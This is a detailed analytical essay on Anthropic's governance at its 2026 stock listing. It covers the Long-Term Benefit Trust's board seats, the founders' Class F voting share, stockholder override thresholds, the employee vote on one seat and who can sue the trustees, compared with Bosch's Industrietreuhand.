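The general vote fills the three board seats that the Trust does not. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that, in a September draft of the prospectus, these seats belonged to Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and a third director the company had not yet named. If every Class A share backed rival candidates, those candidates would get 49.9 percent of the vote and lose all three seats to the founders' choices.

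The same majority decides most stockholder resolutions. If investors propose that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, for instance, the founders can defeat the proposal even if every other stockholder supports it. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

Besides holding the Class F share, the seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together they own about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9 percent of the company. Class N holders own at least a third of the stock, so the founders' shares make up at least 14 percent of Class A, which adds about seven percentage points to their 50.1 percent. Rijo found in the exhibits that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. By the same method, all the shares that the public bought in the offering carry only about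 5 percent of the general vote.

The founders therefore have more money to lose from a bad decision than the trustees do. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If they give away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged, the seven will together own slightly less than 2 percent of the company, but the Class F share will still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Their financial position will then be more like the trustees', although each will still have shares worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

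The Trust elects 57 percent of the directors, and the Founder LLC casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Popular AI explains that adding these figures is meaningless because the first is a share of board seats and the second is a share of votes. The Trust has no votes on general matters, and the founders cannot use the general vote to fill the Trust's four seats.

The board makes some decisions and stockholders make others. Under ordinary Delaware rules the board appoints and dismisses officers, so four Class T directors voting together could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They could not remove him from the board, because that takes a stockholder vote, and the founders have the majority in the vote for his seat.

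The board must first approve a merger agreement, and then the holders of a majority of the voting power must usually adopt it. Four Class T directors can stop a merger at the first step and the Founder LLC can stop it at the second, so neither can complete one alone. Charter amendments normally follow the same two steps.

Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts. That is plausible in practice, since several founders hold senior jobs in the company and two sat on the board at the listing. It describes the charter less accurately, because the Class F share does not elect a majority of the directors, and the directors choose the executives.

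### When the founders disagree or leave

The Founder LLC's seven members are the Amodei siblings, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of them directs the Class F share, so any four can cast the entire 50.1 percent even if the other three disagree.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote. Suppose three founders favor a proposal, two oppose it and two abstain, while the Class A shares split 60 to 40 in favor. Of the Class F share's 50.1 percentage points, about 30.1 go to the supporters and 20 to the opponents. Adding the Class A votes gives 60 percent in favor and 40 percent against, matching the Class A split. Public investors therefore have real influence over the general vote when the founders are divided, though they still elect none of the Trust's directors.

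As founders leave, fewer of them are needed for a majority. If six remain, they can split three to three, in which case the Class A vote decides. If three remain, two of them can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote in a company worth over a trillion dollars. The Class F share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Vonk notes that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

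Class A stockholders would then have the whole general vote and elect the three directors who had depended on the founders, though not necessarily all at once. KSL reports that after the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. If the three general seats fall into different groups, an investor with a majority of Class A would need three annual elections to win them all.

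Many American companies once staggered directors' terms to slow hostile takeovers, though most large ones now elect every director each year. At Anthropic, the Trust's four seats would already keep a hostile acquirer from gaining a board majority, so staggered terms would matter most if the Class T share ended. Anthropic has planned for that possibility, and says in the filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

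If the founders left while the Trust still held its share, the Trust would be the most powerful single voter in board elections. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. That overstates the power of trustees who cannot set strategy, but no other stockholder would be guaranteed a majority of anything.

### Why Nasdaq calls Anthropic a "controlled company"

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to decide on executive pay and board nominations. It relaxes these rules for a controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. The usual example is a business with a parent company or a dominant founder. Even in a controlled company, the audit committee must be independent.

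KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power over the board. The founders' 50.1 percent vote fills only three of the seven seats. The Trust counts as controlling Anthropic even though it owns none of the company's economic value and has no general vote. Nasdaq's label describes who elects the board, and doesn't imply that the Trust manages the business or could win a stockholder vote on a merger.

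Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. This is awkward because Anthropic presents the Trust as independent of management, yet the Trust's power allows a senior manager to sit on a committee that would otherwise consist of independent directors. The committee does not elect the Class T directors, so the Trust keeps its main power. But the committee gets advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee, so management learns early about changes in the body that oversees it.

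### The same powers at Bosch

The table compares the powers of the Trust and the Industrietreuhand one by one. The Anthropic columns draw on the October filing, accounts of the final prospectus, and Delaware's default rules, some of which a charter can change.

| Power | The Trust | Others at Anthropic | The Industrietreuhand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Four of seven, with an employee say over one | The Founder LLC decides the other three | Ten of twenty supervisory board members; employees elect the rest |
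| Removing directors | The four it elects | The Founder LLC decides on the other three | The ten it elects |
| Setting dividends | No vote | The board decides | Decides with its majority of shareholder votes |
| Changing the charter | No general vote; a class vote on changes that would harm its own share's rights | The board proposes and the Founder LLC has the majority to approve | Has the three-quarters majority it needs |
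| Approving a sale | No general vote; advance notice under the charter before the listing | The board approves a merger first, then the Founder LLC has the majority to adopt it | Can approve a merger or the sale of a large business, but cannot sell the foundation's shares |
| Instructing managers | No authority | The board directs them | Can give binding instructions |

The Industrietreuhand has some version of all six powers because it holds 93 percent of the votes in a GmbH, where shareholders can decide almost every major question. The Trust securely holds its part of the first two powers and can influence the rest only through directors who may disagree with it. The Trust has a stronger position in board elections, since it elects a majority of Anthropic's board, while the Industrietreuhand elects exactly half of Bosch's supervisory board and depends on the chair's second vote to break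 a tie.

The difference in legal form affects who controls dividends. The Industrietreuhand decides each year how much money the Bosch foundation will receive. At Anthropic, the board alone decides whether to pay a dividend, and the trustees have no vote. The company expects to pay none in the foreseeable future. Until it does, the Public Benefit Fund can raise money from its $70 billion stake only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

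The two companies also resist a buyer differently. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down such an offer.

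A bidder for Anthropic would fail even after persuading nearly every investor to sell. If it went around the board and bought every Class A and Class N share that the founders do not own, the Class N shares would convert to Class A and the bidder would own about 91 percent of the company. It would still have only about 45 percent of the general vote, because the Class F share has 50.1 percent and the founders have their own Class A shares. If the founders stayed united, the bidder could not elect any directors. At Bosch, by contrast, a bidder who won over the Industrietreuhand would have the votes but almost none of the capital.

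## How the Trust's seats grew from one to four

In 2023 the Trust had the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The charter raised that number in stages, reaching three of five in November 2024, and a later charter raised it to four of seven in February 2026. The trustees were often slow to use each new right, so the board usually had fewer Trust-elected directors than the charter allowed.

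### The schedule in the charter

Anthropic had planned something like the Trust since the company's first year. The documents for its 2021 Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic worked on the legal structure and looked for suitable people.

The Trust replaced the committee when the Series C round closed in 2023. That round raised $450 million from investors including Google and Salesforce. Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and, at the same time, gave Series C and later investors a board seat of their own. The Trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares. According to loops, an amendment in September 2026 merged them into one.

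Anthropic promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years, with earlier steps that depended on time and on how much money the company raised. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust would elect one, then two, then three of the five directors, but did not say what the milestones were.

The milestones were in the charter, which Anthropic has to file with the State of Delaware. Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who follows the governance of AI companies, obtained a copy and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The post and the discussion under it show that the last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

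The funding condition was met first, by a wide margin. The last step took effect in November 2024, so the board must have recorded the $6 billion in about March 2024. Amazon added $2.75 billion that March to the $1.25 billion it had invested the previous September. In May 2024, Time magazine, citing the charter and Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, reported that the Trust could elect one director and would be able to elect two from July and three from November.

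Time also asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of its recent funding. Yet their money brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

The Trust gained its fourth seat when the board grew from five seats to seven. Zinner dates the right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026. Under the 2024 charter, the Trust did not control two seats. Holders of voting common stock had one, and holders of voting preferred stock had the other. By October 2026 the common stockholders had two. The Trust and the common stockholders had each gained one seat, and the Trust's share of the board had fallen from 60 percent to 57 percent.

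### Who filled the seats

The table sets the Trust's rights beside the directors it had on the board at each date.

| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected directors on the board |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of five | None, though the plan was to elect one that month |
| May 2024 | One of five | One, after Jay Kreps joined |
| July 2024 | Two of five | One |
| November 2024 | Three of five | One |
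| May 2025 | Three of five | Two, after Reed Hastings joined |
| February 2026 | Four of seven | Three, if the Trust elected Chris Liddell |
| April 14, 2026 | Four of seven | Four, after Vas Narasimhan joined |
| May 22, 2026 | Four of seven | Three, after Kreps resigned |

Anthropic said explicitly that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. Another director, Luke Muehlhauser, left the board at the same time to focus on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The board therefore still had four members, with one of its five seats empty.

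The empty seat may have left the trustees without a veto over changes to the terms of the Class T stock. Such changes required, among other things, the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. With five directors, that means four votes, so two Trust-elected directors could have blocked a change. In the second half of 2024, however, the Trust had elected only Kreps, and the other three directors made up exactly 75 percent of the four who were serving. If the rule counted serving directors and not seats, those three could have met the board threshold without her, and the trustees could have gained a veto by making one more appointment.

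The Trust also chose Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board*. He joined Kreps, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, so the Trust had elected two of the five directors. But the 2024 charter left only two seats for directors the Trust didn't elect, and the Amodeis and Razavi held three. Unless the charter had changed by then, one of them held a seat that the trustees were entitled to fill.

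Daniela Amodei probably held this seat. In the comments on an earlier post by Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one participant recalls that common stockholders first controlled her seat, that control passed to the Trust in November 2024, and that the trustees never replaced her. If so, Anthropic's president spent about fifteen months in a seat designed to make the board less dependent on management and investors. The trustees could have replaced her during that time, so they had some leverage. They may simply have been content with her.

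Liddell was appointed on February 13, 2026, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on April 14, and Anthropic credited the Trust with his appointment. It added that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." A majority of the seven directors is four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make three, so Anthropic must have been counting either Liddell or Daniela Amodei as the fourth.

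If Liddell was the fourth, the Trust had elected four people from outside the company, but if it was Amodei, the majority announced in April included one of the executives whom the board oversees. Some commenters on Stein-Perlman's post thought Amodei was more likely, while loops inferred by elimination that it was Liddell. Later evidence favors Liddell, since the September draft of the prospectus put Daniela Amodei in one of the three seats that the general stockholder vote decides. She may have moved there when the board grew to seven, leaving her old seat for the Trust to fill.

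### The complaint about delay

In his first post, Stein-Perlman urged Anthropic to disclose whether the Trust had elected anyone. Kreps's appointment became public shortly afterward. One reader suspected that Anthropic had announced it in response to the post, but Stein-Perlman thought it was more likely a coincidence or the result of questions inside the company. When Time published the schedule, Stein-Perlman stopped worrying about the secret milestones.

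The delay remained unexplained. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman asked why an appointment planned for September 2023 was not made until May 2024, and later pointed out that the trustees had not filled Muehlhauser's seat either. Two years later, loops made the same complaint about the seat Kreps had left.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the question. In 2024 the company said the trustees would elect replacements for two departed trustees "in due course", but that statement was not about the board.

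Anthropic met its original promise early. The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors thirty months before the deadline and had a majority in place thirteen months before it. The complaint concerns the seventeen months in between, when the Trust could have had a majority but did not. Outsiders can easily miss the difference between having the right and using it. As late as October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) described the right to elect a majority as something the Trust would have "eventually", though the Trust had held it for almost two years.

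### The vacancy after Kreps

The Trust's majority, which Anthropic announced in April, lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. That left three Trust appointees (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three other directors (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi). Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Suppose management had proposed a large financing agreement with a supplier, and the Trust's three directors had opposed it because they thought the terms gave away too much. On most boards a tied vote defeats a motion, but at Anthropic, Amodei could break the tie and approve the agreement. If the same three directors had instead proposed more safety testing before a model's release, Amodei could have broken a tie to reject the proposal. If Kreps had still been on the board and voted with them, they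 would have won both votes four to three.

Directors do not have to vote in blocs like this. Razavi might have shared the worry about the supplier, or Liddell might have liked the deal. Amodei would have had a conflict on a question about his own job and could not have broken the tie. If he had also abstained from the vote itself, the Trust's directors could have won by three to two. The vacancy therefore harmed the Trust most on ordinary business, where the chief executive has no personal conflict but may well have strong views.

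The Trust's directors had one crude defense, which was to deny the board a quorum. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones, which at Anthropic means four directors. Unless the bylaws set a lower number, three directors could have prevented a meeting from doing business by staying away. That would have been hard to reconcile with their duties, and it would have blocked their own proposals too.

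The trustees could have ended the problem by electing a fourth director, since the seat was theirs to fill. They had not done so by October 7, when loops described the board, and apparently still had not in early December. Neither they nor Anthropic seem to have said why. The Trust was short of trustees for part of this time. A suitable candidate must also have no conflicts of interest with Anthropic, which sells to, buys from or competes with much of the technology industry.

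Anthropic's October filing says that the Class T directors will form a majority of the board's "authorized" members. That count includes empty seats, so the statement is true however many are vacant. Employees now have a say over one of the four Class T seats, so the trustees can be sure of filling only three on their own. Anthropic also adopted a new charter when it listed, so the tie-break that loops described may no longer apply.

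A charter can guard against the effects of a vacancy like this. Delaware allows a company to give some directors more votes than others, so Anthropic could have let the remaining Class T directors cast the vote of any who left. Three directors would then have had four votes between them until the trustees found a replacement. The charter that loops describes gave the deciding vote to the chief executive instead.

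### How Bosch handed over control

The executors of Bosch's founder kept control of the succession for about two decades, then transferred nearly all the votes to the Industrietreuhand's predecessor at once rather than in stages.

A shareholder with 20 or even 40 percent of the votes loses every simple-majority decision when the other shareholders vote together. One or two directors out of five can likewise be outvoted, although they can question the managers, read the board papers and try to persuade their colleagues. The first two steps of Anthropic's phase-in therefore mainly let the Trust's directors take part in board discussions, and only the third could give the Trust control.

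Bosch and Anthropic also differ in who was in charge during the wait. At Bosch, it was the executors, whom the founder had chosen and who were to some extent testing themselves. At Anthropic, the founders and investors who elected the other directors kept control before the Trust had its majority, even though the Trust was supposed to balance their influence.

The executors had less reason to compromise because Bosch did not have to win over new investors every year. Anthropic needed billions of dollars from people who had never seen a structure like the Trust, and it could hardly have asked them to wait twenty years while it settled the details.

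### What staging gained and what it cost

The need for outside money is the best argument for the phase-in. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. That board owed stockholders no duty to increase profits, but pressure from investors and staff brought Altman back within five days. Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it could not, partly because even directors elected by the Trust owe duties to stockholders.

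He could also have pointed out that the Trust had not yet elected anybody. An investor who disliked the idea of trustees choosing the board could see that they would start with one seat and watch how they used it. Anthropic raised about $7 billion in the year to May 2024, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the phase-in helped. Amazon and Google, which provided most of the money, accepted non-voting shares anyway.

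Anthropic gave two other reasons. It called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes before the trustees had full power. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on the design, told Time that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work." Anthropic also argued that a young company works best with simple governance, and that outside checks become more important as its effects on society grow.

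The phase-in gave investors and managers some time to get used to the Trust, but little evidence about the people who would eventually run it. When the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, its trustees had elected one director, eight months behind schedule. Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026.

The second reason depends on how long a company counts as young. Anthropic expected its effects on the public to grow with its technology, and a funding milestone is a reasonable way to track that growth because larger models cost more to train. But it also means the Trust gains power only after the money has been raised. Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion by the time Kreps joined the board, so directors the Trust had not elected settled the terms of those deals.

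Those terms helped the Trust in one respect, because they kept votes away from two very large investors, but they did less to limit Anthropic's financial dependence. Daniel Colson, who heads the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that if Anthropic ran short of money, its directors might feel obliged to partner with a big technology company or accept some other unwelcome condition. Directors elected later inherit such commitments and usually need the other party's agreement to undo them, though they can refuse new deals.

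The listing looks like an even clearer case of the board deciding without a Trust majority. Kahn reports that Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft registration statement in June 2026, a few weeks after Kreps left. In September the company asked its stockholders to approve the extra votes for the founders. If the vacancy lasted throughout, the board prepared the largest change to Anthropic's voting structure since 2023 with three Trust-elected directors instead of a possible four. Those three, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, may have supported every part of it, and a fourth might have too.

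The phase-in ended in November 2024, so it does not explain the later gaps. Its main drawback was that it limited the Trust's seats during the previous eighteen months, when Anthropic made its first big agreements with Amazon and Google. That limit was defensible for a company that might otherwise have struggled to raise the money. The later gaps were in seats the trustees were already free to fill, and neither nervous investors nor an untested design explains why they left them open.

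## Who can overrule, sue or dissolve the vote-holder

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it gave its stockholders a way to change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent. In its announcement that year, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company also promised the trustees "sufficient independence" to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Their independence depended partly on how hard it was for stockholders to use this override.

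### The stockholders' failsafe

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an important change to the Trust or its rights. The trustees and stockholders could agree on it. The trustees and directors could also agree on it, but only until the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make the change alone. Morley and colleagues call this last route "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees", since investors would not be stuck with trustees who behaved erratically.

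The supermajority of stockholders required to stop the experiment grew over time, so stopping it was fairly easy at first and much harder later. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic would learn from experience and would need a firmer commitment to the Trust as the technology became more powerful.

Stein-Perlman published the charter's threshold figures in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the threshold with either a large share of all general votes or separate majorities in three groups. The requirements changed in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

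| Way to reach the threshold | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All general votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Group by group: founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least half |
| Group by group: other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |

Suppose there are 100 general votes. The founders hold 30, the Series A investors 20, later investors 30, and employees and others 20. Before November 2025, a vote of all stockholders needed 75 votes. The group-by-group vote needed only 43, made up of 16 from the founders, 11 from the Series A investors and 16 from the later investors. From November 2025, the group-by-group vote needed 56.

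Founders and investors who agreed could thus change the Trust with a modest share of the votes. Investors who disagreed with the founders had a much harder task. In the example, everyone except the founders has 70 votes, too few for a vote of all stockholders, and the group-by-group vote fails without the founders. The failsafe therefore worked best for founders and investors acting together, the same alliance the trustees would face if they opposed a profitable plan that management favored.

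The separate vote for Series A stock may have given the Trust some protection. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led that round in 2021, so its investors were probably more sympathetic to the Trust than later ones. A change to the charter also needed approval from 75 percent of the board, so once the Trust had elected two of the five directors, those two could block it.

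### The argument that the Trust was powerless

None of these figures was public when Stein-Perlman argued on the blog AI Lab Watch in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how large. Stein-Perlman suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to do it. Even if those investors never tried, the trustees might avoid decisions that stockholders disliked because they knew they could be overruled.

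Stein-Perlman also concluded that Anthropic most likely withheld the percentages because they would look bad, since it could easily have published them. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report on it, but did not ask for the strongest possible Trust and accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trustees did something illegitimate.

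One reader replied that few boards of any kind are very effective, and that outsiders should expect this one to be mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise. Another distinguished between a structure whose design guarantees failure and one that fails in practice. Stein-Perlman's worry was about the design, which can be settled by reading the documents, but reading them won't reveal whether five busy people will use their powers.

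The charter addressed part of the criticism by excluding nonvoting preferred stock from every threshold, so Amazon and Google could not use their nonvoting shares to overrule the trustees, however many they owned. The thresholds were respectable, at least from November 2025, which weakens the inference that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing. Stein-Perlman called the absence of bad news a small positive update and later tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable, though public information still did not show how many votes each shareholder held.

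Stockholders could still intimidate trustees by threatening to abolish the Trust, but less easily. The threat works only if they can plausibly carry it out, and gathering 85 percent of the votes would be slow and hard to hide. In the Trust's first two years, however, the founders and their main investors needed only simple majorities in three groups to abolish it.

### What the trust agreement kept hidden

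The charter sets out the rights of the Class T share, while the trust agreement governs the trustees who vote it. Stockholders who wanted a more compliant Trust might not need to amend the charter, because they could amend the trust agreement to change how trustees are chosen and leave the share's powers intact. Charter amendments required the approval of 75 percent of the board, but outsiders could not tell whether a similar rule protected the trust agreement.

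Loops studied the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026, shortly before the listing, and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Under that charter, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Loops concluded that any procedure for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman had noticed similar protection in the earlier charter, which on one reading prevented Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T stock as long as that stock existed. Stein-Perlman, who claimed no expertise in corporate law, said this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside.

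Just before the listing, Anthropic had still not disclosed the Trust's rules, according to a Wall Street Journal article of October 22, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, the company filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, by Rijo's count.

It is unclear whether Anthropic filed the trust agreement. American securities rules require companies to file their important contracts and any voting trust agreement, which is a reason to expect at least some of the Trust's documents among the filings. But the Trust is probably not a voting trust in the legal sense, and Anthropic may not be a party to every document that governs it. The company did file its pre-listing charter, and the prospectus describes several rules that were previously secret. However, a prospectus summary can leave out the definitions and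 exceptions that would decide a dispute.

### One seat and the employee vote

The listing brought a new check on the Trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the October filing, one of the four Class T directors is the "designated" director. The trustees choose this director, but the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and send it to an employee vote. The committee can do the same when the trustees try to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, also mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats.

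The removal rule covers most disputes that are likely to matter. Suppose the designated director votes to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. A disagreement about safety is not misconduct, so the trustees can only remove the director without cause. If the committee refuses, the employees decide whether the director stays.

Waiting for the director's term to end might not help. The trustees could choose a successor, but the committee could refuse again and the employees could reject the new candidate. Under Delaware's default rule, directors stay in office past their terms until a successor takes over, so the incumbent could remain for years.

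This procedure is the best support for Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the designated director sides with the three directors whom the founders elect, the four can outvote the other three Class T directors to approve a model release or a budget. The employees can stop the trustees from replacing the designated director.

But the founders and employees cannot arrange this on their own. They need a designated director, chosen by the trustees or their predecessors, who disagrees with the trustees. They also need the nominating committee to refuse the removal. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, but she would ordinarily need the support of its other members. The co-founders cannot vote with employees as holders of Class E shares, because those shares go only to other employees.

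Even an alliance that managed all this could not choose the designated director. If the seat were empty, the employees could keep rejecting candidates, which would leave three directors on each side. The trustees could still replace the other three Class T directors at any time, and the Class T share would keep its rights. Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can defeat the Trust on a particular board decision if one director cooperates, but they cannot take over its seats or abolish it.

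It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls the employee revolt that helped restore Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, after which most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's rules seem to formalize this kind of employee power. Anthropic's employees depend on its managers for their jobs, and many own shares that could lose value if the trustees slow the company down. But many also joined because of its stated commitment to safety, so they might support a trustee's warning about a dangerous model more readily than investors would.

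A formal vote has one advantage over a revolt, because it decides who fills one seat without forcing the whole board to resign. But employees can still threaten to quit over the other three seats. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by threatening to quit, without a formal vote.

### How the Class T and Class F shares can end

According to 凤凰网, the Trust keeps its role until 85 percent of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the Trust decides to withdraw and the board approves.

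The 85 percent figure matches the higher threshold in the old charter. The easier group-by-group vote does not obviously fit the new structure, because its groups depended on classes of preferred stock that private investors held before the listing. If that vote has been removed, the Trust is now considerably better protected from Anthropic's stockholders than it was in 2023.

The old charter measured the threshold against all outstanding votes, so not voting had the same effect as voting against. If the new rule works the same way, 85 percent is nearly impossible to reach in a listed company, because many small investors never vote their shares. If the holders of a fifth of the Class A shares don't vote, a unanimous vote by everyone else produces only 80 percent.

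Withdrawal requires fewer people to agree. The trustees would need approval from a board whose majority they elect. By contrast, the 2023 design let trustees and directors amend the Trust together only until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, and required the stockholders' consent after that. This prevented trustees from using the directors they had elected to expand their own powers. Giving up power is less dangerous to investors, but the public could lose its only representatives, however imperfect, without having any say.

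If the Class T share disappeared while the founders still had their Class F share, the founders would gain the most. The Class F share already decides the election of every director not elected by Class T, so the founders could presumably fill all seven seats. An investor who dislikes the trustees therefore has to consider whether founders without that check would be better.

The Class F share can also end. The Founder LLC loses it when too few founders remain, and 凤凰网 reports that the founders can choose to give up control starting ten years after the listing, in November 2036.

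When the Class F share ends, the board also becomes staggered, with one of three groups of directors up for election each year. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members.

In a Delaware company with a staggered board, stockholders can normally remove directors only for cause. If that default applied to the Trust's Class T directors, who serve staggered terms, the trustees could wait up to three years to replace one whose judgment they no longer trusted. Anthropic's charter can override this default, and the Trust's general right to remove its directors suggests that it does.

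If both special shares are gone, ordinary stockholders elect all the directors. An investor with a majority of the votes could win two or three seats at the first annual meeting and a majority of the board at the second. Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, and its directors would still have to balance profit with its mission. But since 2020, Delaware law has let a public benefit corporation change its purpose or become an ordinary company with the approval of the board and a simple majority of the outstanding votes, unless its charter requires more. An investor who controlled the board and held most of the votes could make either change.

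### Who can sue the trustees

Trustees who neglect a trust's purpose are breaking its terms, and a court can remove them or order them to comply, but only if someone entitled to sue asks it to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries, so the right to sue belongs to Anthropic and to groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings.

Morley and colleagues do not say how large a holding is enough. If the minimum were 1 percent, a group would have needed shares worth about $15 billion at the offering price.

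Stein-Perlman first suspected that this right was a way for stockholders to control the Trust, but later reported, in the discussion under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had called it a normal feature of Delaware law, relevant only if the Trust breaks the rules. The second reading is more natural because courts do not usually replace a trustee's honest judgment with their own. A stockholder who merely disliked a director the trustees had chosen should therefore lose in court.

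The larger problem is that those entitled to sue may have more reason to challenge active trustees than passive ones. Suppose the trustees leave a board seat empty for two years or approve of everything management does. Anthropic could sue them, but its board would normally make that decision, and the trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic's executives may be happy with passive trustees, and large investors may be even happier. If the trustees instead used the directors they elected to delay a profitable product, both groups would have a strong reason to look for a breach.

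The right to sue therefore gives stockholders more protection against trustees who interfere too much than it gives the public against trustees who do too little. A committed group could try to close this gap by buying shares, but it would need a lot of money and patience. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund owns a large stake and has a charitable purpose, but it is the company's own fund, so it is not an obvious candidate to sue the company's trustees.

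The Court of Chancery appoints an enforcer only if a purpose trust has none, so a member of the public who thinks the Trust's enforcers are too lenient probably cannot ask the court for another. State attorneys general oversee charitable trusts, but Anthropic's lawyers organized the Trust under the Delaware statute for noncharitable purposes. The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, whose job is to ensure that Delaware's courts and law apply. It does not supervise the other trustees' decisions.

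OpenAI, by contrast, has made commitments to California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum under which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. An attorney general may lack the time or political will to pursue a breach but, unlike Anthropic's stockholders, he or she has no shares that might lose value if the company delays a product.

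Anthropic's directors are much easier to sue than its trustees. Stockholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A group of ordinary investors could therefore get a case into court, although the directors would have a strong defense because the duty is so loose.

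The trustees may also need to enforce their own rights against the company. They can request any information or resources they reasonably need for the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. An uncooperative management could use these exceptions to keep trustees poorly informed without removing anyone. The trustees' best remedy would probably be to ask the Class T directors, who are entitled to see the company's records in order to do their jobs.

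### Who can challenge the Industrietreuhand

No supermajority of investors can overrule the Industrietreuhand, the vote-holder at Bosch. It can amend the articles of association alone, and the family, with 7 percent of the votes, can neither pass nor block an amendment. German law usually also treats extra votes as a special right that other shareholders cannot take away without the holder's consent, so the Industrietreuhand could probably defend its voting share even if it lost its majority.

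The foundation has no votes to reclaim, and the family cannot use its own votes to obtain more. But German law gives shareholders some rights that do not depend on votes. Those with at least 10 percent of the capital can demand a shareholders' meeting and put questions on its agenda. The foundation has more than 90 percent, so it could call a meeting about the Industrietreuhand's conduct and speak there, though it could not vote. Any shareholder of a GmbH can also ask the managing directors for information, inspect the books and challenge an unlawful resolution in court.

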